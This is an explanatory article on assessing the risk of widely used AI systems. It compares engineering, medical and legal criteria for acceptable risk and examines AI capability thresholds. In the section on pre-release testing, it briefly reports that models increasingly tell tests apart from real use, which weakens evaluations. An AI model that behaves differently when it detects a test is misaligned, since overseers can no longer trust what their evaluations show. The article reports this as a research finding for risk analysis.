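# Risk assessment for AI systems deployed at societal scale: how much risk is reasonable, why some harms appear late, and how to find them earlier

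## What does it mean to assess the risk of an AI system that a whole society uses?

Risk assessment means finding out what harm a product or activity could cause, how likely and how bad that harm would be, and whether the people in charge should accept the risk. Engineers do this for bridges and aircraft, and drug makers do it for medicines. AI developers, regulators and researchers now do it for general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots, which can write, answer questions, program and do many other tasks.

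Some of these systems are among the most widely used products in the world. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users for its chatbot ChatGPT. In late February it had 900 million, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. Google's parent company Alphabet says its Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). These are the companies' own counts, one weekly and the other monthly, and many people presumably use both products, so adding them together would overstate the total.

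Anyone deciding whether to release an AI system that a whole society will use has to consider how much risk is reasonable, why some harms appear only after years of use, and how to find those harms earlier.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a frayed cable, a toxic solvent, or a chatbot's tendency to state a wrong drug dose with confidence. Risk combines the severity of a possible harm with its likelihood. The chatbot's tendency is a hazard even if nobody asks about the drug, but the size of the risk depends on how many people ask, how often the answer is wrong, how many of them act on it, and how badly the dose harms them.

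When analysts can put numbers on both the probability and the severity of a harm, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. The result, called the expected harm, is useful for ranking risks but doesn't distinguish a certain small harm from an unlikely large one. One certain death a year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a thousand deaths have the same expected harm, though few people would treat them alike.

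International standards define "risk" differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO 31000, a general standard for all organisations, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is about safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A company that follows the wider definition can list a delayed product launch in the same risk register as an injured user. The paper gives priority to the safety definition for the most capable AI systems, and that definition is more suitable wherever the public bears the risk.

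Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. It is almost never zero, so whoever releases a product accepts some of it on behalf of the users.

Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses, while marginal risk is the risk it adds to a stated baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 of every million people who ask a chatbot about chest pain wrongly stay at home and come to serious harm, compared with 10 of every million who type the same words into a search engine. The chatbot's absolute risk is 12 in a million, and its marginal risk against the search engine is 2 in a million. If the baseline is instead a nurse's telephone line where 3 callers in a million come to the same harm, the marginal risk is 9 in a million. The marginal risk might be negative compared with no advice at all, because the chatbot would send some people to hospital who would otherwise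 have waited.

The right baseline depends on what each person would have done without the product. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) suggests that Americans with little or no health insurance may come to rely on chatbots for guidance. Without a chatbot, many of them may well get no guidance at all, while a well-insured patient may see a doctor. The same product can therefore lower the risk for one group and raise it for another.

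### The steps of risk management, with a chatbot as the example

Health questions make a good test case because so many people ask them. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published a report on the subject at the start of 2026. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day*, 200 million of them asked at least one health question a week and 40 million asked one every day. More than 5% of all prompts were about health.

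Standards differ in detail, but Ziosi and colleagues find the same core stages in most of them: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

In **planning**, the team sets the scope by writing down what the system is for, who will use it and under what conditions. It also sets the criteria for how much risk it will accept. It should do both before it has any results, since a team that already knows its failure rate will be tempted to call that rate acceptable. The scope of a chatbot is hard to define. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, yet one prompt in twenty concerns health, so a plan that covered only office work would miss a large part of the real use. The plan also has to cover unintended uses, such as a parent asking for an infant's dose of an adult medicine, and foreseeable misuse, such as someone asking how much of it would kill. Ziosi and colleagues judge that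 methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. That is hard to promise for a product that gives medical answers to strangers, so a developer might instead set a maximum rate of dangerous answers as its criterion. Older safety fields use such numerical limits, along with a duty to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

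**Identification** is the search for what could go wrong. It covers the source of a risk, the event that could follow, the controls that might stop it, and the consequences. In the health example, the source might be an outdated guideline in the model's training data, and the event an answer that wrongly lists two drugs as safe to combine. A pharmacist might catch the error, but if nobody does, the patient bleeds. OpenAI told Axios that it works with clinicians to identify risks, which makes sense because a software engineer would miss many of these sequences.

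**Analysis** estimates the likelihood and severity of each chain. To estimate how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice, testers could collect several thousand realistic health questions, have doctors grade the answers, and weight the results by how often users ask each kind of question. It is harder to estimate how many people follow the advice, because doctors cannot tell that from the transcripts.

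**Evaluation** compares the result with the criteria from the planning stage and leads to a decision to release, restrict or delay the system, or to reduce the risk further. The term can be confusing because AI developers usually call any test of a model an "evaluation". In risk management, those tests belong mostly to analysis, and evaluation is the judgement that follows.

**Mitigation** reduces the risk until it meets the criteria. Ziosi and colleagues sort measures by whether they act on the training data, the model, the system around the model, or the wider world. Removing quack cures from the training data is an example of the first kind. Axios reports that, according to OpenAI, its GPT-5 models are more likely than earlier ones to ask follow-up questions, look up recent research, hedge, and refer users to a professional. Insurance against lawsuits would not count as mitigation, because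 it protects the company without reducing the patient's risk.

After mitigation, the team has to go back to analysis because safeguards create risks of their own. For example, a chatbot that sends everyone with a headache to the emergency department will overcrowd it. Recording, consultation and monitoring run alongside all five stages.

### The risk to one user and the risk to a society

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person comes to harm over a given period. Societal risk covers how many people in a population come to harm, how often, and how many at once. It also includes damage to things people share, such as trust in public information.

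The risk to one user can look very different from the total harm across a society. Suppose each day that a person asks an AI system health questions carries a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a serious injury. A person who asks every day would wait about 2,700 years, on average, for that injury. Among the 40 million people who ask every day, it would happen about 40 times a day, or 14,600 times a year. A health ministry could not ignore that total, even though a sensible user might ignore their own risk.

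The most obvious effect of scale is a greater number of exposures, which grows as more people use the system and as each person uses it more. Consumers were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day to ChatGPT by mid-2025, according to a summary of an OpenAI study on the data site Voronoi, and the user base has grown considerably since. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people in a sample of accounts sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. An estimate of risk per user that was right in the first month may therefore be too low by the sixth, even if the software has not changed.

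A system used at this scale also has more varied users. More than half of ChatGPT's active adult users now mainly use a language other than English, and the fastest relative growth has been in Africa and Asia. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) shows that people over 35 send a growing share of messages in nearly every country. An average failure rate can hide large differences in risk between groups of users. If 99% of users face a risk of 0.5 in a million and the remaining 1% face 50.5 in a million, the average is only 1 in a million. That 1% might be speakers of a language in which nobody tested the medical answers, or children, whom OpenAI leaves out of these usage statistics.

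Another risk is correlated failure, where the same fault harms many people. Different doctors make different mistakes, but a model that serves everyone can repeat one mistake wherever the same question comes up, and an update can spread a new one to every country in an afternoon. Suppose a million people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If the chances are independent, about 1,000 people will be harmed, and almost always between 900 and 1,100. If all the harm depends on a single fault that is either present or absent, the expected number is still 1,000, but there is a 999-in-1,000 chance that nobody is harmed and a 1-in-1,000 chance that all million are. Hospitals can plan for 1,000 patients, but no country keeps a million beds in reserve. Real systems fall between these two cases because people phrase their questions differently and the same question can produce different answers,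 as Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*.

Finally, wide use affects people who never chose the product. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, whose victims may never have used a chatbot. A parent who skips a child's vaccination because of a chatbot's bad advice exposes other people's children to disease. Customers of businesses that use AI may also deal with a model without knowing it, and OpenAI's products reach 2.5 million businesses, according to its finance chief, Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*. Users can weigh the benefit against the risk and stop using the product, but bystanders do not have that choice, and a survey of users will not include them.

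### Three kinds of harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by source: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. Sorting by how the harm becomes visible is more useful for finding it early.

Sudden and visible harm comes from an event that people recognise as it happens. If criminals use an AI system to break into a hospital's computers and the wards shut down, staff know within hours that something is wrong, though they may take longer to learn what part the AI played.

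Rare harm repeated at scale is much harder to see. The 14,600 injuries in the example above would be spread over a year and many countries, and each would look like an isolated mishap to the doctor who treated it. The pattern appears only when somebody collects and compares the cases.

Accumulative harm builds up through repeated use, with no single event that is clearly harmful. Someone who takes every symptom to a chatbot might, over several years, lose confidence in their own judgement or stop seeing a doctor who would have noticed other problems. Every answer could be correct, so a reviewer who read all the transcripts might find no errors. Weidinger and colleagues raise a similar concern about harmful "relationships" between people and chatbots, which may develop in unexpected ways as the interaction continues. Such harm usually has a long latency, which is the time between exposure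 to a cause and the appearance of its effect.

The boundaries are not fixed. For example, a society that slowly comes to depend on one system for medical advice suffers no visible harm until the system fails, and then the harm is sudden.

### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Pre-deployment evaluation is any testing of a system before users get it. Developers give the model sets of questions with known answers, hire people to provoke it into dangerous behaviour, or run trials with volunteers. Weidinger and colleagues compare this with the simulations that aircraft designers run before anyone flies, and note that early detection makes fixes cheaper and more thorough. A test can change a decision without proving that a system is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the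 models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also warn that reliable testing has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. This is one cause of the evaluation gap, the difference between what tests before release indicate and what happens afterwards.

What a test can find also depends on whether it covers the model, the product or the product in use. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. The product also includes the interface, hidden instructions, search tools and memory of earlier conversations. The product in use includes a person, who may be tired, frightened or fourteen years old. A model can pass a medical exam even if the product fails a patient who leaves out an important symptom. Similarly, Weidinger and colleagues note that AI-written code may run correctly but still cause trouble because users misunderstand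 it and apply it in the wrong place, a problem that testing whether the code runs won't reveal. They cite a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of the interaction between people and the system. The share may have risen since, but the count shows how heavily early testing concentrated on the model alone.

Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of a system and its effects once it is in use. Medicine has relied on it for decades because some side effects are too rare, or too specific to one group, to appear in a trial. Weidinger and colleagues describe how reports to VAERS, a US database of health problems after vaccination, helped to reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, following COVID-19 vaccination. The finding led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for the group most affected, males aged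 12 to 17. For AI products, the equivalents include incident reports and the analysis of real conversations, which can also supply better questions for the next round of tests. But incident reports depend on somebody noticing that a particular thing went wrong and connecting it with the product, and accumulative harm has no single event to notice. Weidinger and colleagues say that understanding the risks of long, personal use requires more longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, than researchers had published by 2025.

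## How do engineering, medicine and law decide how much risk is reasonable?

Deciding whether to accept a risk requires a criterion as well as an estimate of the risk, and older fields have developed several. Aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical limits. British safety law requires companies to keep reducing a risk until the next step would cost far too much for the safety it adds. Railway engineers compare a new system with those already running, and drug regulators weigh a medicine's harms against its benefits. Courts apply their own test, after the fact, of whether someone took enough care.

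### Numerical limits

The best-known limit in safety engineering is one in a billion per flight-hour, for failures that could bring down an airliner. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, ties the permitted probability of a failure to its severity:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
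| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The last figure came from a rough calculation. In the 1960s, British regulators preparing to certify Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours, and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one per 10 million flight-hours for all such faults together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit.

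The limit therefore applies to each type of failure. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one model each fly 90,000 hours. A single type of failure exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of happening, but 100 such types would together cause about nine accidents. The method protects passengers only if engineers have found nearly all the ways the aircraft can fail.

No manufacturer can fly a billion hours before certification, so engineers calculate the probability of failure from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent units each fail about three times in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation is badly wrong if a fire or a shared design error can disable both units, so the FAA wants a separate analysis of common causes. The FAA also generally rejects a design in which one failure leads to catastrophe, whatever the calculated probability,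 and it does not accept a calculated one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for highly complex systems. Manufacturers can then use "development assurance", a disciplined process of specifying, building and checking the system. The process becomes more rigorous as the possible harm becomes more severe.

Britain's nuclear limits concern the risk to an individual. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, to publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) explains how it chose the limits. A yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. HSE set the maximum for members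 of the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It chose 1 in a million as the "broadly acceptable" level because that is about the risk of electrocution at home, which people don't change their behaviour to avoid.

HSE calls risks between the two figures "tolerable", meaning that people will live with them to get a benefit, as long as somebody keeps them under review and reduces them where possible. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), now the nuclear regulator, still uses both figures. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that they guide its inspectors and are not legal limits. For accidents that could kill 100 or more people, ONR's figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

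Numerical risk limits are partly a political choice. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, US nuclear operators must keep the yearly chance of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000, while the French limit is ten times stricter.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires companies to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), even risks in the broadly acceptable band. Without this duty, a company that had met a numerical limit might skip a cheap change that would make its plant much safer.

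The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a mine owner's duty to keep the roof and sides of underground roads secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that the owner could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to prevent the breach. The Court of Appeal said the risk had to be weighed against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could leave the risk in place only if that sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

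HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate to spare five workers bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. For harder cases, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* allows a company to refuse a safeguard only if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor".

Suppose a safeguard costs £5 million and would prevent harm that analysts value at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP, the answer depends on who is at risk and how high the risk is. HSE reports that nuclear inspectors have started from the position that a safeguard can be required even if it costs up to 3 times the value of the harm it prevents for workers, 2 times for members of the public at low risk, and 10 times for those at high risk. This safeguard costs 2.5 times the value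 of the harm, so the company would have to install it to protect workers or members of the public at high risk, but could refuse if the public risk was already low.

These factors are rules of thumb, and neither HSE nor the courts have defined when disproportion becomes "gross". Most cases never get as far as a calculation. Inspectors first check whether the company follows established good practice, and a company cannot use a favourable calculation to justify falling below an existing standard. If a technology is too new to have established good practice, the company has to follow whatever existing practice is relevant and then compare the risk with the cost of reducing it further. ONR doesn't accept being unable to afford a measure as a sufficient reason for leaving it out.

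The trade magazine SHP criticises this legal basis, pointing out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim and predates the 1974 Act under which HSE now enforces safety law. In a later case under that Act, *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories*, the House of Lords confirmed that courts must weigh the likelihood of a risk against the cost of eliminating it.

ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk. A very dangerous activity could pass the test if every possible safeguard were extremely expensive, so British regulators combine ALARP with the numerical bands.

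### Comparison with existing systems

French railways use a test called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". A new transport system must be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in service. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes GAMAB as one way to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

The word "overall" allows trade-offs. Suppose existing metro lines cause three deaths from collisions and two at the platform doors per billion journeys. A driverless line with one death from collisions and three at the doors would pass, because the total falls from five to four. GAMAB requires a marginal risk of zero or less, with existing systems as the baseline. Engineers don't have to put a price on a life or work out how much risk the public would tolerate. ONR has a similar policy for new reactor designs, which must be at least as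 safe as a comparable plant already operating or under construction anywhere in the world.

The result of a risk comparison depends heavily on the baseline, as US rules for medical devices show. Manufacturers can bring many devices to market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which may itself have entered the market the same way. After several such comparisons, a device may have little in common with anything that researchers tested thoroughly. DePuy used this route for a metal-on-metal hip implant in its ASR line, which it recalled in 2010 because unusually many patients had needed a second operation.

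GAMAB also compares rates, so a new system that is as safe per journey as the old one passes the test even if it carries ten times as many passengers and therefore causes ten times as many deaths.

### Benefit against risk

Drug regulators judge whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for particular patients with a particular condition, because any strict limit on harm would rule out some useful medicines. Chemotherapy, for example, kills some patients, but doctors give it to people whom cancer would probably kill sooner.

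Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consider how serious the condition is, how well existing treatments work, what benefit the trials showed, and whether doctors can manage the risks. They write down the evidence and uncertainties for each, then decide by judgement rather than by formula.

In 2004 the FDA approved natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, after a trial in which it cut relapses by about two-thirds. Within months the makers suspended sales because a few patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Researchers later put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over roughly 18 months of treatment. In 2006 the FDA allowed the drug back under a restricted programme, after patients told the agency that they wanted the choice. The same risk would almost certainly have kept a drug for a mild condition with good alternatives off the market.

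Thalidomide is an even starker example. Around 1960, doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The hazard was the same in 1998, when the FDA approved the drug for patients with a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent pregnancy.

This method works best when the person who takes the risk also gets the benefit and can discuss both with a doctor. It is harder to defend when one group benefits and another is harmed.

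### Negligence and "unreasonable risk"

Judges usually deal with a risk after it has injured somebody. In common-law countries such as the US and Britain, people can be liable for negligence if they fail to take reasonable care and so injure someone to whom they owed it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand gave a famous account of how much care that means. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner should have kept someone on board if the burden of doing so (B) was less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

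B < P × L

Suppose an unattended barge has a 2% chance each year of causing $500,000 in damage, which is an expected loss of $10,000 a year. If an attendant would prevent every accident, an owner who leaves the barge empty is negligent if the attendant would cost $6,000 a year, but not if the attendant would cost $15,000. An attendant who could prevent only half the accidents would reduce the expected loss by $5,000, so the owner would not be negligent for declining to spend $6,000. P, the probability used in this test, therefore has to be the reduction in probability that the precaution brings.

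ALARP is stricter than Hand's formula, because it often requires a company to pay for safeguards that cost more than they save. For example, in 1973 two analysts at Ford, Grush and Saunby, estimated that preventing fuel leaks when American cars and light trucks roll over would cost $11 a vehicle, or about $137 million in total. They expected the change to prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles, which they valued at $49.5 million in total. The cost was about 2.8 times the benefit, so Hand's formula did not require the change. ALARP would have required it with a factor of 3, but not with a factor of 2.

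The analysts valued each death at about $200,000, a federal government figure. At $700,000 per death, the change would have passed Hand's test too. When the analysis became public, many people objected to weighing deaths against the cost of an $11 part at all. Courts seldom do such calculations, and Hand later acknowledged that judges could rarely measure the quantities in his formula.

Several US statutes forbid or restrict "unreasonable risk", but the phrase's meaning varies. Before the Consumer Product Safety Commission issues a mandatory safety standard under its main statute, it must find that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once had to weigh costs in a similar way for toxic chemicals. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's ban on asbestos products, partly because the agency had not shown that milder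 measures would be inadequate. Under a 2016 change to the law, the EPA must decide whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable without considering cost, and considers cost only when choosing restrictions.

### When a small risk reaches a billion people

HSE considers a 1-in-a-million chance of death per year broadly acceptable. If a product exposes each of its billion users to that risk, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. A limit on individual risk is the same whether a product has a thousand users or a billion.

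Engineers use frequency-severity curves, usually called F-N curves, to show how often accidents kill many people at once, which measures of individual risk leave out. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. The regulator draws a downward-sloping limit on the same chart, and the curve should stay below it. A Dutch guideline for chemical sites sets the limit at F = 0.001/N², so the allowed frequency falls by a factor of 100 when the number of deaths rises by a factor of 10. Events that kill at least 10 people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and those that kill at least 100 no more than once in 10 million years.

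The 1,000 deaths a year could produce very different curves. If users die one at a time in unrelated incidents, F is 1,000 at N = 1 and zero at N = 2 and above. If a shared fault kills a million users together once in 1,000 years, F is 0.001 for every N up to a million. Adding up F over all values of N gives the expected deaths per year, which are 1,000 in both cases. The shared fault exceeds ONR's limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people by a factor of 100, while the separate deaths don't count towards that limit because each incident kills only one person.

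F-N limits therefore work well for disasters but can miss deaths that accumulate steadily. Such deaths may also go unnoticed in mortality statistics, since several million people in any population of a billion die every year. ALARP is more useful for these risks because the value of a safeguard grows with the number of users. A software fix that halved the 1,000 deaths would save 500 lives a year. At £2 million a life, that would justify spending £1 billion a year, even before the regulator applied a disproportion factor.

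A regulator also has to decide what counts as one source of risk. HSE recognised that the public faces the combined risk from all reactors, and in 1988 it suggested limiting a whole programme of modern reactors to one considerable accident in 10,000 years. By 1992 it had settled on a limit for each plant, because it could not know the risks of future designs and the government would have to approve stations one at a time. An AI regulator could set a limit for each model, for each company or for all AI systems together, but a strict limit on each model could still allow a large combined risk.

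### Who bears the risk and who agreed to it

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much more risk people accept from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. He assumed that society had already found an acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so accident statistics would show what risks people were willing to accept. He compared the deaths per hour of exposure to various activities with estimates of their monetary benefit. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks, such as those of hunting and skiing, about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones, such as those of electricity generation. He also found that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit.

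Critics challenged both Starr's numbers and the assumption behind them. Otway and Cohen reanalysed his data in 1975 and found that the results were very sensitive to how they handled the figures. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people directly about 30 activities and technologies, and found that people wanted most of these to be safer. People may live with a risk without approving of it, because they don't know about it or can't do anything about it. Involuntary risks in the survey also tended to be new and poorly understood, so it is hard to say how much of the gap Starr found was due to choice.

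HSE's limits reflect the same intuition less strongly, since the maximum risk for the public is only 10 times lower than for workers. HSE also argued that the people who bear a risk should have a say, alongside experts, in whether it is tolerable. Its example was a dam that endangers the people living below it but benefits others farther away. Some groups need extra protection. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

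People choose risks to different degrees. A rock climber usually knows the danger and can stay at home, while a miner may be unable to find other work. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain chose to use it but probably doesn't know how often it is wrong. An employee may have to use the same product at work, and the victim of a scam carried out with it never chose to use it. A single risk limit for "users" would treat all these people as though they had consented equally.

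### What transfers to general-purpose AI

Aviation's numerical limits depend on failure data. Engineers know roughly how often a pump or valve fails, but they have no comparable data for the parts of a language model, and they cannot assume that two copies of the same model will fail independently. Safety regulators also do without numerical limits or estimates in some situations. The FAA exempts certain evacuation equipment from its probability rules because too many factors affect an evacuation. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, does not use numerical risk estimates for deliberate attacks because an intelligent adversary plans and adapts. Criminals who misuse AI also plan and adapt, so numerical estimates of misuse risk face the same problem.

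Drug approval needs a defined use. The FDA can approve thalidomide for leprosy and keep it away from pregnant women, but a general-purpose chatbot reaches students, patients and fraudsters in the same release. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such a system's capabilities depend on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the software around it, and that most AI risk standards were written when systems had narrower purposes. GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as a comparable existing one, has a related problem because no single existing system does everything a chatbot does.

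Most of these methods also need an authority that can overrule the company. Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk, and companies must show that they meet it. AI companies, by contrast, mostly governed themselves through loosely defined voluntary commitments. Without an inspector to challenge it, an ALARP assessment could become a company's opinion of what it can afford. Hand's formula can be applied without a regulator or a defined use, but only if a victim can trace an injury to the product, which is especially difficult when harm builds up slowly.

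Some researchers think the older methods can still help if AI developers adapt them. Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision, and that a strict threshold could tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. They still want companies to state how much risk they would accept, because a limit set in advance makes it harder to rationalise a bad result. Companies would then use that limit to work out which AI abilities would make the risk too great, and test for those abilities, which are easier to measure than risk. Koessler and colleagues also want regulators to explore such limits, because they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set them.

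In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) propose using safety cases for AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. They say AI researchers have adopted the name but focus too heavily on tests just before release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not simply because it didn't crash in testing. They want a safety case to begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. This approach could work without precise failure rates, but somebody would still have to decide how much residual risk is acceptable, and for which uses.

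The history of the one-in-a-billion rule gives some support for starting with imperfect numbers. British regulators based the rule on rough assumptions, and the FAA has kept it because aircraft designed under it and the rules against single failures have proved acceptably safe in service. But the FAA based that judgement on decades of flights and accident investigations. AI developers who start with a rough limit will need comparable records of harm from deployed systems before they can tell whether the limit was a good one.

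## How do AI companies and AI laws set the limit today?

The developers of the most capable AI systems mostly write their own limits. Typically, a company commits to stronger safeguards once a model can do a specified thing, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon. California and New York require large developers to publish documents setting out such commitments and to follow them, and the European Union has a similar code of practice. Unlike aviation and nuclear regulators, none of the three sets a maximum probability of harm.

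### Why companies use capability thresholds

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest that one for AI might prohibit a system from raising the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is instead defined by what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry when it gives people with basic technical training enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide, to create a known biological or chemical threat.

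Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because they deal directly with the harm that people want to avoid. A common scale also lets a company compare different dangers and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. But someone has to estimate the probability of events that have never happened, and the company has to state publicly how much harm it would accept.

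Capability thresholds are easier to apply, since testers can set the model tasks and engineers can prepare safeguards in advance. But a model's ability is only one cause of harm. A model that can help design a virus is more dangerous if laboratories sell synthetic DNA without checking who is buying it. Choosing a capability threshold also involves a judgement about acceptable risk, which the company may never state. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to derive their capability thresholds from a stated risk limit. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have published capability thresholds without the probabilities that would justify them.

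Measuring capabilities has also become harder. OpenAI treats any one round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts and tools may reveal more later. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. By August, its most concrete task-based tests no longer detected improvements in its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

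That threshold matters because AI that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is reached if the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July. It decided that a steady rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

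*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met the threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to extensive non-public data from the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold already. If well-informed reviewers can disagree by months about when a threshold was crossed, a developer has considerable freedom over when its safeguards take effect.

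### Working from an ability to an amount of harm

Analysts use risk modelling to try to connect what an AI system can do with the harm that would follow. They choose a scenario, divide it into steps, estimate the harm without the AI system, estimate how the system changes each step, and combine the results.

Suppose criminals use ransomware to lock a hospital's files and demand payment. All the numbers in this example are invented. Without the AI system, criminals make 200 attempts a year. They get into the network in 20% of attempts, spread through it in 50% of those cases, and then disable the backups in 40% of those. Multiplying these gives a 4% chance of success, or 8 successful attacks a year. At $5 million each, the baseline harm is $40 million a year.

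Now suppose the AI system doubles the number of attempts to 400, raises the chance of getting in to 30%, and raises the chance of spreading to 60%. The chance of success becomes 7.2%, which means about 29 successful attacks a year and $144 million in harm. The system's marginal risk is $104 million a year.

A company can also use the model in reverse. Suppose it decides that a system may add no more than $20 million in harm a year, and the system affects only the first step. Total harm rises by that amount, to $60 million, when the chance of getting in rises from 20% to 30%. The company could therefore set its capability threshold at that level of help and design a test to measure it. Koessler and colleagues want companies to link their capability thresholds to a limit on harm in this way.

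The $144 million figure depends on five estimates: the number of attempts, the three probabilities and the cost. If each could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, and all the errors went in the same direction, the true figure could be anywhere from $19 million to $1.1 billion. The model would also leave out any kind of attack that the analysts had not imagined.

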